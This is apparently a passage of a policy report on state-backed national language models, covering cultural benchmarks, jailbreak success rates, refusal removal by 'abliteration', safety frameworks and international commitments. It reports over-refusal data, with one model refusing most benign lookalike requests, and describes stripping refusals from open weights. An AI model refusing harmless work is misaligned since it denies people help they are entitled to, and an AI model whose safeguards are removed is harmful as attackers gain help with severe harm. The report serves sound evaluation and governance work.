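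Shared rules are less prone to this problem if they name a specific harm. A ban on helping someone make a biological weapon means much the same in Korean, Arabic and Romansh. Article 10 of the Swiss charter should also suit other countries. It keeps final decisions with humans and forbids the model to seek power or its own preservation, and a government has no obvious cultural reason to want the opposite.

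Political rules are more likely to cause problems when outsiders test a model. A foreign safety institute looking for dangerous abilities has to ask the model many sensitive questions and see how its filters respond. A government that wants to hide its political filters could refuse that access, which would block tests for weapons-related abilities as well as censorship.

State use can create a more direct conflict. The Swiss charter requires the model to refuse requests involving violence even if they sound legitimate, which would make it a poor assistant for an army. A government that wants AI for defense will probably ask for an exemption, and if it also funds the developer, it can write the exemption itself. Allies might accept an exemption for translating intercepted messages, but they would have more reason to object to one for building cyberweapons, since a model trained to build them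 could leak or spread.

Publishing a model's weights gives citizens some protection from censorship, because they can examine the model, remove its political refusals and run their own version. It also lets attackers remove the refusals that protect against severe harm. A government can prevent this by offering its model only through a hosted service, such as South Korea's planned free chatbot, but then the public has to trust whoever sets the filters.

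## How do sovereign models perform on cultural and safety tests?

Outsiders can check whether a model serves a country's language and culture as promised. Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University were among the first to try this across several countries. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), they found that national models often did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions about their own countries, and that simple tricks could get many of them to give harmful answers. Results from 2026 are less negative on both points for some developers. But most of the newer safety tests still measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a poor guide to how much it could help someone build a weapon.

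### The Seoul National University study

Chae and colleagues call a model sovereign if a domestic institution built it, largely with local data, and presents it as a national alternative to English-centered models. This definition doesn't require public funding, so the ten models they study include private products such as Naver's HyperClovaX and Alibaba's Qwen2. The ten also include two American models for comparison.

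The team gave each model between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, 787 in all. The questions came from sources such as naturalization, high school and civil service exams. Each model answered every question five times, and the team averaged the results. For the safety test, the team sent the models harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks.

| Model | Developer | Home language | Correct answers (%) | GPT-4o on the same questions (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
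|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClovaX | Naver, South Korea | Korean | 71.7 | 87.6 | – |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | Korean | 44.8 | 87.6 | 36.5 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | Thai | 45.8 | 72.7 | 34.0 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | Norwegian | 61.4 | 95.1 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | French | 95.2 | 98.1 | 56.8 |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | French | 86.7 | 98.1 | 73.6 |
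| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | Chinese | 85.3 | 81.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | Chinese | 85.3 | 81.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Meta, United States | English | 97.0 | 100.0 | 15.6 |

GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX by 15.87 points on the Korean questions and Typhoon by 26.87 points on the Thai ones. Only the two Chinese models beat GPT-4o in their home language.

HyperClovaX averaged 68 percent across all six languages, well behind Mistral-123B (76) and Qwen2-72B (79), but it beat both by more than 14 points in Korean. Naver's work on Korean evidently helped, though not enough to make up for GPT-4o's greater general ability.

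The results for the two models adapted from Llama3-8B are more discouraging. Typhoon scored 1.3 points below Llama on the Thai questions, and the Nordic model scored 1 point below it on the Norwegian ones. These differences are too small to show that the extra training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped on exam questions. The Nordic model also scored lower than Llama in the other five languages, and it averaged 49 percent overall, compared with Llama's 62.

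Chae and colleagues tested whether models do better in their home language, but the result was inconclusive. The ten home results averaged 77.3 percent and the fifty others 65.0 percent. If there were no home advantage, a gap that large would still occur about 11 percent of the time. The comparison also doesn't adjust for difficulty. The English questions, which were the home test for both American models, were so easy that no model scored below 83 percent on them.

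Fifteen native speakers, two or three per country, then graded open answers and short stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. For cultural fit in the Norwegian answers, GPT-4o got 5.0 and the Nordic model 1.8. In Thai, Typhoon got 3.0, behind LG's Korean model at 3.5. HyperClovaX had one clear success, scoring 4.7 for cultural fit on the Korean story against GPT-4o's 4.3.

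The raters' comments are more informative than scores from so few people. HyperClovaX and LG's Exaone both advised guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress, which guests don't normally do. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) had credited HyperClovaX with "a deep understanding of the language and cultural nuances".

### How much the attack results show

For the safety test, Chae and colleagues wrote ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request into 75 ready-made jailbreak texts, which gave 750 outputs per model. Attacks succeeded 15.6 percent of the time against Llama3-8B, and between 32.2 and 73.6 percent against models the researchers attribute to "smaller companies with limited global reach".

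That description doesn't fit the developer at the low end of the range, Alibaba, which is one of the largest technology companies in the world. The detailed results leave out GPT-4o and HyperClovaX, so Meta is the only American developer in the comparison. Attacks succeeded against its larger model, Llama3-70B, 14.5 percent of the time, about the same rate as for its small model. They succeeded more than half the time against the large Qwen2 and Mistral models. The results show a clearer gap between Meta and the other developers than between frontier and national developers.

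The attack rate also combines harms of very different severity. One request was for instructions to build a remotely detonated device, but two were for essays defending colonialism or slavery. None concerned biological weapons or hacking.

The team finished its main experiments before December 2024, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and used only one method of attack. The 750 outputs came from just ten requests, so they carry much less information than outputs from 750 separate requests would. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. According to *JailMeter* (2026), this disagreement makes published success rates unreliable. The paper proposes counting an attack as successful only if the model gives a complete answer that serves the malicious purpose.

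### Newer results on language and culture

Korean models were already improving as the study ended. In an appendix, Chae and colleagues report that LG's Exaone3.5-32B, from December 2024, scored 75.2 percent on the Korean questions, above both HyperClovaX and Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B but 12 points below GPT-4o.

*Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards* (2025) tested models on Korean exams from elementary school to college level. LG's older, small Exaone3 clearly beat other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but closed commercial models did much better than the open ones.

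LG built K-EXAONE for the national contest with government support. In a more recent comparison, from January 2026, LG AI Research tested it against two Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | K-EXAONE | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIcK (Korean language and culture) | 83.9 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 74.6 |
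| KoBALT (advanced Korean) | 61.8 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| KMMLU-Pro (professional knowledge in Korean) | 67.3 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 62.4 |
| WildJailbreak (resistance to jailbreaks) | 89.9 | 79.1 | 85.5 | 98.2 |
| KGC-Safety (LG's own safety test) | 96.1 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 92.5 |
| Korean sensitivity (part of KGC-Safety) | 94.3 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 86.3 |

Chae and colleagues took their Korean questions from a collection called CLIcK. DeepSeek's model, which wasn't built specifically for Korea and is nearly three times as large as K-EXAONE, beat it on all three tests of Korean language and knowledge. Against Qwen3, which is almost exactly the same size, K-EXAONE won on language and culture but lost on professional knowledge. Local work seems to improve a model of a given size, but a foreign developer can match the improvement by building a bigger one. Chae and colleagues' main conclusion, that a home-built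 model isn't automatically the best one for its country, still holds, but the very large deficits they measured no longer apply to the best Korean models.

The case for a national model is strongest for languages that large companies neglect. In October 2026 the Swiss team released new versions of Apertus with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller one scored 65.7 on translation from German into the standard written form of Romansh, a Swiss language with tens of thousands of speakers. Google's Gemma 4 31B, nearly four times the size, scored 49.3. Gemma scored higher when the target language was Thai or Hindi.

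The new Apertus models also sometimes name another company as their creator, especially in less common languages, which is embarrassing for a national model. The developers found no other company's identity in the data they used for the later stages of training. They suspect the models picked up the false identity from text written by other models.

### Why local training can weaken safeguards

A language model's refusals depend on the same parameters as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. When a developer trains the model on billions of words of Thai, every step adjusts those parameters to predict Thai text better. If the new text contains no harmful requests followed by refusals, nothing in the training reinforces refusing, and the model can become less likely to refuse. Fine-tuning on helpful answers can have a stronger effect, because every example shows the model doing what the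 user wants. Refusals that a model learned mostly in English may also work less reliably in Thai.

A developer can try to prevent this by training for several goals at once:

total loss = loss on local data + λ × loss on safety examples + β × distance from the original model.

The "loss" is the error that training reduces. Careless adaptation uses only the first term. The second term keeps examples of refusals in the training data, and the third penalizes the model for behaving very differently from the original. The developer chooses λ and β. If they are too low, the safeguards weaken. If they are too high, the model learns little Thai or starts refusing harmless requests.

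The Seoul results fit this explanation. The attack rate was 15.6 percent for Llama3-8B, 34.0 percent for Typhoon and 70.8 percent for the Nordic model. The Nordic model answered five of the ten harmful requests without a jailbreak, while Llama answered none.

However, Chae and colleagues attacked the chat version of Llama, which includes Meta's safety training. Meta also published a raw version without that training, and a developer that starts from it has no safeguards to lose and must build its own. The danger to users is the same, but the remedy differs. A ministry that pays for an adaptation should therefore ask which version the developer started from, and should test the finished model instead of relying on Meta's results.

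Developers can also add safeguards after a model is trained. ETRI, a Korean government research institute, made safer versions of LLaVA and Qwen, two open models that work with images and text. ETRI reports that they gave safe responses 93 and 97 percent of the time on the HoliSafe-Bench test. Adding safeguards this way is much cheaper than training a new model, and other governments could do the same with the foreign models they already use.

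Adding safeguards can make a model refuse harmless requests, and the Swiss team measured this effect in Apertus. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples it used for fine-tuning were refusals, so Apertus learned most of its caution in later stages. On a set of difficult requests that only resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6 percent after fine-tuning and 81.5 percent by the end of training. Refusing is reasonable for some of them, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model often declines harmless requests. Safety scores should always come with a refusal rate on requests like these, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on many safety tests.

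### Attacks on newer models

LG's safeguards have improved quickly. On WildJailbreak, a public test that LG didn't write, K-EXAONE scored 89.9, up from 62.8 for LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0. K-EXAONE scored higher than both Chinese models but lower than OpenAI's. So if a state-backed developer decides to fix the problems the Seoul team found, it can fix many of them within one generation of models.

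I would give less weight to K-EXAONE's 96.1 on KGC-Safety, because LG wrote the test and its list of harms while developing the model. The test has 2,260 cases, ten for each of 226 kinds of harm, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judges the answers. The "Korean sensitivity" cases use the constitution, Korean laws such as the National Security Act, and "verified historical consensus" as standards. LG gives territorial disputes as an example of historical distortion, so a foreign model could plausibly lose points for describing the Dokdo dispute neutrally.

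Other local tests cover risks that a foreign developer could miss. The phone company KT and Korea University built one with 14,135 samples for models that handle images as well as text. Edaily reports that part of it covers Korean problems such as lease fraud. However, its categories of harm come largely from international regulations, the research literature and OpenAI's safety documents, according to *KSAFE-MM* (2026).

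LG AI Research reports that K-EXAONE 2.0, the model that reached the third stage of the contest, averaged 94.6 across KGC-Safety and a second test about geopolitically sensitive situations. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 averaged 89.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Max averaged 65.2. The gap between the two Chinese models is another reason not to assume that all Chinese base models are equally risky.

Apertus has improved less. In the Swiss team's tests, attacks from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks, succeeded against the small model 26.5 percent of the time, down from 35.2 percent for the first version. The rate for the large model fell from 31.9 to 29.1 percent. Both did better than Llama 3.3 (39.2 percent), but attacks on a small Qwen3.5 model succeeded only 1.6 percent of the time. The small Apertus model almost always refused plainly worded harmful requests, so its weakness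 is jailbreaks, as it was for the models in the Seoul study.

### Which harms the developers test for

LG's January report covers two safety tests, WildJailbreak and KGC-Safety, which score how a model responds to harmful or sensitive requests. They don't measure how much the model would help a weapon maker or hacker who had removed its refusals, which matters more for a model with downloadable weights. NAVER Cloud's 2024 report likewise covers "harmlessness" in Korean and English.

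The Swiss team tests for much more. It uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that roughly measure hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. The two new Apertus models answered 53.5 and 56.7 percent correctly, about 2 points more than their predecessors and slightly less than Llama 3.3. Guessing would give 25 percent. The scores show that the models know relevant facts, but not that they could guide someone through making a weapon.

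The developers therefore also examine every release candidate by hand, and a single serious risk can block the release. As with the first Apertus, they test the model with its safeguards bypassed. They do this by copying the model and applying abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the pattern of internal activity most closely linked to refusing. They also give these copies to independent testers.

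The review covers nine subjects, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, child sexual abuse and information operations. The team keeps the criteria secret because they could help an attacker, but offers the review report on request. This is a serious effort for a public research project, and other state-backed developers could copy the method.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defense against malicious use is still the models' limited ability, so the manual review will matter more as the models become more capable.

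Amazon's tests of a small commercial model show the kind of safety testing a richer developer can do. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an outside study that tested, with nearly 800 participants, whether the model helped people plan attacks. The model stayed below Amazon's overall danger threshold, but it improved the technical side of plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring. A developer that releases its model's weights can't rely on filters, so it needs to find such problems before release.

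The nine subjects in the Swiss review do not include loss of control, in which a model evades its operators or acts against their instructions. This omission is fairly minor for Apertus, because its developers did not design this release to work as an agent. It matters more for K-EXAONE, which LG trained to use software tools over many steps and which can fix real bugs in code. LG's "future risk" category includes getting around AI safety mechanisms, but the test covers only what the model writes in response to a prompt. A better test would give the model tools, a task and an opportunity to break the rules.

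These practices vary so much between two countries that they are a poor guide to what developers in India or the Gulf do. HUMAIN's promise of safety training is too vague to compare with these practices.

### Tests by governments

Most of the 2026 results above come from the developers, who chose the tests and the rival models. A government safety institute could repeat the tests independently, but public examples of a government testing a specific domestic model are hard to find. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* reports one, in which the Korean government used its own tools to evaluate Kanana Essence 1.5, a model that handles both images and text, from the internet company Kakao.

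It was a sensible way to build expertise, but Kakao isn't leading any of the three teams left in the national contest. The government could require each team to submit its model for testing before the weights go public, along with a copy that has its refusals removed. The contest's scoring gives the teams little reason to run such tests on their own.

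## Have the state-backed developers joined the existing safety commitments?

Most state-backed developers have made no public promise to test for severe harm. Of thirteen prominent ones, only five signed the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and as of December 2025, two of those five had not published the safety framework they promised. None of the thirteen builds frontier models today, which makes the gap less dangerous. The gap matters most in South Korea, where the three teams left in the national contest have joined none of the main commitments and may soon have far more computing power.

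### What the four commitments require

Companies that sign the Seoul text, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agree to decide in advance how much risk of severe harm is too much, test their models against those limits, and publish a framework explaining how they do it. The UK government (2024), which secured the commitments jointly with South Korea, announced that 16 companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. Four more companies signed later. The official list, on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last changed in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due.

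No official body checks whether companies keep these promises, and a company that breaks them risks only its reputation. The most useful public record is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It lists which signatories have published a framework and which haven't, but METR does not vouch for what the frameworks contain.

The EU code of practice has more force. Its safety chapter is meant for the few developers whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they assess those risks throughout a model's life, often with methods at least as good as the state of the art unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. They also divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they always have to describe in advance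 what a more dangerous model would look like.

The Commission's AI Office oversees the code and chairs a taskforce of signatories. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it meets its legal duties. But the Commission can fine companies that neglect those duties, while the other three commitments carry no such penalty.

At its summit in February 2026, India's government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of company pledges. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, describes two of them. Companies pledged to measure how people use AI across the economy and publish anonymized findings by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. They also pledged to improve how they test AI systems in different languages and cultures.

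Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes these as "safety commitments", which overstates them. Testing in more languages could reveal a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Tamil. But neither pledge mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a company could keep both without checking for any of these risks. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) finds that the summit moved the international agenda away from safety and toward the spread and adoption of AI. No inspector checks whether companies keep the pledges, though they are supposed to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima process.

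That process began in 2023, when the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects and publishes reports from organizations on how they follow the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* bases its questions on the code's 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents.

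Participants must report every year. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organization comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided links that work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can delist an organization that stops reporting, gives false information or acts against its own report, but someone else would usually have to discover the false information first.

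A Hiroshima report is also weak evidence that an organization builds advanced AI, since companies that only use it can report too. Only two Korean organizations had reported by the end of November 2026, and one was Fayston Preparatory School.

### Who has signed

The table uses the official lists for Seoul, the EU code and Hiroshima, and The Asia Group's account for India. That account's list of signatories may be incomplete, so "not named" doesn't necessarily mean that a developer didn't sign. The last column uses METR's record from December 2025, except for Naver's framework, which is newer. A dash means there is no firm evidence either way.

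| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | EU code | India, 2026 | Hiroshima report | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Not named | No | February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Not named | No | None by December 2025 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | No | No | Not named | No | – |
| Naver, South Korea | Yes | No | Not named | No | 2024, replaced July 2026 |
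| LG AI Research, South Korea | No | No | Not named | No | – |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | No | No | Not named | No | – |
| Upstage, South Korea | No | No | Not named | No | – |
| Mistral, France | Yes | Yes | Not named | No | None by December 2025 |
| Cohere, Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | October 2026 | February 2025 |
| Sarvam, India | No | No | Yes | No | – |
| BharatGen, India | No | No | Yes | No | – |
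| Apertus team, Switzerland | No | No | Not named | No | – |
| AI Singapore | No | No | Not named | No | – |

The Technology Innovation Institute is the Abu Dhabi government's research center that developed the Falcon models. Naver is in the table because it received state support until it was eliminated from the Korean contest in January 2026.

Five of the thirteen state-backed developers have signed the Seoul commitments, and three of those five have published a framework. Of the eight that have not signed, Sarvam and BharatGen have signed only the Indian pledges, which don't deal with severe harm. The other six, HUMAIN, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, the Apertus team and AI Singapore, appear on none of the four lists.

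Some of these absences mean less than others, because the EU code mainly concerns companies that sell in Europe and the OECD accepts reports only from some jurisdictions. The Korean absences from the Seoul list are the most surprising, because South Korea's government helped persuade 16 companies to sign in its own capital, yet the three teams it now supports have not joined. Mistral's missing framework is similarly awkward, because the deadline fell at a summit in Paris, where the company has its headquarters.

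The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The signatories include small companies such as the French startup Pleias, so a developer doesn't need a large legal department to join. But a name on the list is weak evidence of a commitment on severe harm, because the Commission makes the safety chapter optional for companies that neither build nor plan to build a model with systemic risk. The list doesn't show whether Mistral and Cohere accepted that chapter. If Mistral did, it may have written a framework for the Commission without publishing it.

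State backing doesn't seem to explain which signatories have kept their Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, three of the five state-backed signatories and nine of the other fifteen had published one, 60 percent of each group. Nationality is a better predictor. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with none of the three Chinese signatories.

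Two of those Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, supply the Saudi and Kazakh programs. Neither had published a framework by December 2025, so Saudi officials had no published framework from either company stating which abilities would have stopped the release of humain-m3. The companies' partners in those countries have not signed the commitments.

### Naver's two frameworks

The second version of Naver's framework is much weaker on severe harm than the first, which makes Naver the best example of how a published framework can change.

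NAVER (2024) originally named two dangers. One was loss of control, which it defined as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". It planned to look for signs of this every three months in its most capable systems, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. The other danger was misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. Naver sorted systems by whether they had a general or a special purpose, and by how much they needed safeguards:

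- A general system with little need for safeguards could go out, with monitoring afterward.
- A general system with a high need had to wait for more safeguards.
- A special-purpose system with a low need could go only to authorized users.
- A special-purpose system with a high need could not go out at all.

These rules never specified how bad a quarterly evaluation result had to be for Naver to act, so outsiders couldn't have told whether it had ignored a warning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) therefore lists Naver among the companies whose frameworks have no capability thresholds, meaning defined abilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

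Naver published the second version, *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, on July 7, 2026. It defines nine kinds of risk by combining three groups (users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three things to protect for each (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Naver decides how careful to be based on the type of service, how widely people will use it and how much harm it could do. Services in fields that Korean law treats as high-impact, such as medicine, get an impact assessment before launch if they could do serious harm, and further safety tests afterward. For a narrow service with little potential for harm, Naver puts basic measures in place and fixes problems after launch.

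Naver's new version no longer includes the quarterly evaluations, the loss-of-control category or the rule against releasing high-risk systems. Naver promises to determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't publish those standards or explain what happens to a service that fails. It also no longer mentions biochemical weapons, though they could still come under "life and physical safety".

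Naver had a good reason to pay more attention to services. It now combines its own models with other companies' in search and shopping, and it can't control how those companies train theirs. A shopping agent can also lose a customer's money even if its model contains no information about pathogens. In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center to oversee this work, though the board makes the final decisions. But Naver still develops models, and a model can be dangerous outside Naver's services, especially if the company publishes its weights. Naver could have kept its rules for models when it added the ones for services.

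OpenAI's framework makes the difference easier to see. The comparison uses its second version, which METR quotes at length.

| | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe dangers named | Loss of control, misuse for biochemical weapons | None | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Basis for stricter measures | Purpose and need for safeguards | Field, reach and impact of the service | Abilities of the model |
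| Rule for holding back a release | Yes, for high-risk systems | None stated | Yes, until safeguards are sufficient |
| Limits during development | None | None | Yes, for models with "Critical" abilities |

OpenAI puts a model in its "High" category for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then cannot deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards for it even during development. People can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help, but these definitions at least give an outside expert something to test, which Naver's nine categories do not.

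### Better and worse frameworks

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that helped build K2-Think, has a framework much closer to OpenAI's. It sets one threshold for cyberattacks and another for biology, which covers a model that enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or that helps design much more damaging ones. G42 sets four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security, with real-time monitoring from the second deployment level. Open release is possible only at the lowest security level.

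METR looks for nine elements in each company's framework, including capability thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for stopping a release. By its count, G42's framework contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 version has five and Cohere's has four. METR helped G42 write its framework, so it isn't a fully independent judge of it, but anyone can compare the quoted passages.

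G42's list of dangers is still shorter than OpenAI's. G42 treats autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible later additions, and it has no threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2025, the company promised to publish a transparency report and to have an outside review every year. Those documents could show whether G42 follows its rules, since the framework shows only what the company intended.

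Cohere is the only one of the thirteen developers on all four lists, but METR finds no capability thresholds or conditions for stopping a release in Cohere's framework. The framework covers dangers such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are reasonable concerns for a company that sells AI to businesses, but it leaves out most of the severe harms the Seoul commitments were meant to address. The Apertus team has signed nothing, yet its safety review can block a release. Ranking the developers by signatures would put Cohere first and the Apertus team joint last, which is probably close to the reverse of how carefully they look for dangerous abilities.

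Commitments are still useful to a developer that already tests carefully. Because the Swiss team's criteria are secret, outsiders can't easily tell if it relaxes them for a model it is eager to release. Publishing a threshold before anyone knows the results would make that harder to hide. A successor team would also inherit a public commitment, whereas it could drop an internal practice without telling anyone.

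### Whether the developers are at the frontier

The evidence so far supports only part of the claim that sovereign AI programs add powerful developers without safety commitments. Eight of the thirteen developers have not joined the Seoul commitments, and on METR's reading, only G42 has a framework with both capability thresholds and a rule for stopping a release. However, none of the thirteen is a frontier developer, and even the three Korean teams still in the contest are well behind the frontier.

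The Korean teams, the developers most likely to approach the frontier, have not joined any of the commitments. If one of them trained a model above the EU's compute threshold and offered it in Europe, the EU's safety duties would apply even if the developer had signed no commitment. If it kept the model out of the European market, those duties would not apply, and it would still have made no international promise about severe harm.

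Both parts of the claim could therefore become true of South Korea within a year or two. Sarvam, AI Singapore and most of the others would need much more money or a very capable base model for that to happen.

### Should small models be exempt?

A developer that has not joined the Seoul commitments can argue that they were never meant for it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes their definition of a frontier model, which must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". No current sovereign model does. Full testing for weapons-related abilities is also expensive, and it would be a poor use of money for a university whose translation model can provide less information about chemistry than a textbook. If safety rules made such projects unaffordable, only a few large companies would be left to develop models, with little benefit to safety.

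This reply is right about many of today's small models. It doesn't help Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute much, since a company can't easily accept the status of a frontier developer at a summit and then deny it when the required documents are due. The definition also moves with the leaders, so a developer that stays two years behind will never meet it, however capable its models become. The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so more models cross it as chips get cheaper.

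METR has drafted a sensible alternative for developers below the frontier. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- The model's general ability is below a fixed level, for example the frontier of early 2024.
- On cheap tests of dangerous knowledge, it scores substantially lower than human experts and the frontier models of that date.
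- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

A developer that fails any of these has to do more thorough testing. The initial tests would take a small team few resources, and could start with multiple-choice questions like those the Swiss team already uses. Many small sovereign models would probably pass. The newest Korean models almost certainly would not, since they can work with software tools over many steps, which the leading models of early 2024 could not do reliably. It is less clear whether Apertus would pass.

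The exemption also fails for narrowly trained models, such as South Korea's planned cybersecurity model, because a definition based on general ability could miss them. METR's third condition covers only chemistry and biology, so it would miss the South Korean model too. The cheap tests should catch that model if they include computer security.

The hardest case is a model that has dangerous abilities but is no more capable than others that anyone can already download. The American developers OpenAI and Meta treat this case differently. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a model can cross the threshold even if a competitor's model already gives the same help. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the existence of similar models counts in favor of release. A sovereign model that only matched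 the best Chinese open models would be fine to release under Meta's standard, but might need strong safeguards first under OpenAI's.

Meta's standard is better for deciding whether to withhold a model, because it does little good to withhold capabilities that attackers already have. It is a bad guide to whether to test a model, since each developer could point to the others and nobody would measure anything. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids that problem, and it still works if the open models everyone was pointing to stop improving or have fewer dangerous skills than people assumed.

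Small developers that plan to grow have another reason to write a framework early. Thresholds are most credible when a company sets them before it has spent heavily on the model they might block. In the Korean frontier program, a framework written after the first big training run would be too late to limit that run.

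## Do sovereign programs split the rules on AI safety?

Countries' AI rules differ a great deal, but there is little sign that sovereign AI programs are the main cause. Governments without their own models differ just as much, and many of the differences come from older laws and institutions. The evidence that sovereign programs split the rules is strongest in France and South Korea, where a state that backs a developer has also helped decide which rules that developer must follow.

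### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 19 middle powers and the European Union, as of July 30, 2026, to find out how far the rules differ. The sample covers many of the large model programs, including those of South Korea, Japan, India, the Emirates, France and Switzerland, but not Saudi Arabia's.

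The team looked for rules on general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can do many different kinds of tasks, in four areas:

- Risk assessment: identifying dangers that could cause serious harm or disrupt a whole sector.
- Evaluation: testing a model or system, or checking what its developer says about it.
- Prohibitions: bans on particular uses, abilities or results, along with monitoring for breaches.
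- Incident reporting: telling an authority when AI has caused serious harm.

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 documents, usually counting each relevant section of a document as one provision. They also recorded 205 absences, each only after a researcher had completed a fixed search and found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. Most trackers of AI law leave a blank where they have no entry, so a reader can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked. South Africa had no provisions in any of the four areas, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026.

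The method has weaknesses. Nobody on the team read Korean, Arabic, Hebrew or German well, so they relied on AI translation for documents in those languages. AI models also helped with about 80 percent of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text. The study leaves out defense and national security, where governments may have strong reasons to exempt their own models.

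### Agreement on form, disagreement on force

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. This slightly overstates coverage because it includes Chile, whose only entry is a bill pending in its legislature since 2024. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments "converge on form, but diverge on force". Governments cover the same subjects in similar language, much of it from the same few international documents, but a company that ignores the rules can be fined in one country and face no penalty in another. Sixteen jurisdictions, for example, have a total of 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six are binding. Most of the provisions let companies and agencies test their own systems, and the documents rarely define what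 counts as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI safety institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and it can't require changes.

According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. But according to its detailed findings, Article 30 of South Korea's AI law does impose this requirement, so it is safer to treat South Korea as a partial exception.

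Even where governments worry about the same danger, their rules can be hard to combine. Emirati ethics guidance says that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks whether officials can shut a system down and whether it can copy itself. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and under the EU code of practice, developers commit not to proceed when the risk is too high. All four concern loss of control, but they share no threshold, and a developer could satisfy one and fail another.

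Guidance can have force even when it isn't legally binding, though. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the team that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Banks in the Emirates follow their central bank's AI guidance because they could lose their licenses if they ignore it. So countries may differ less in practice than the 22 percent figure suggests.

### Comparing countries with and without programs

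If sovereign programs split the rules, countries with large programs should differ from one another more than countries without them. The table compares five countries with well-known model programs to four that have none of comparable size. The area counts include bills and guidance, while the last column shows only binding law in force.
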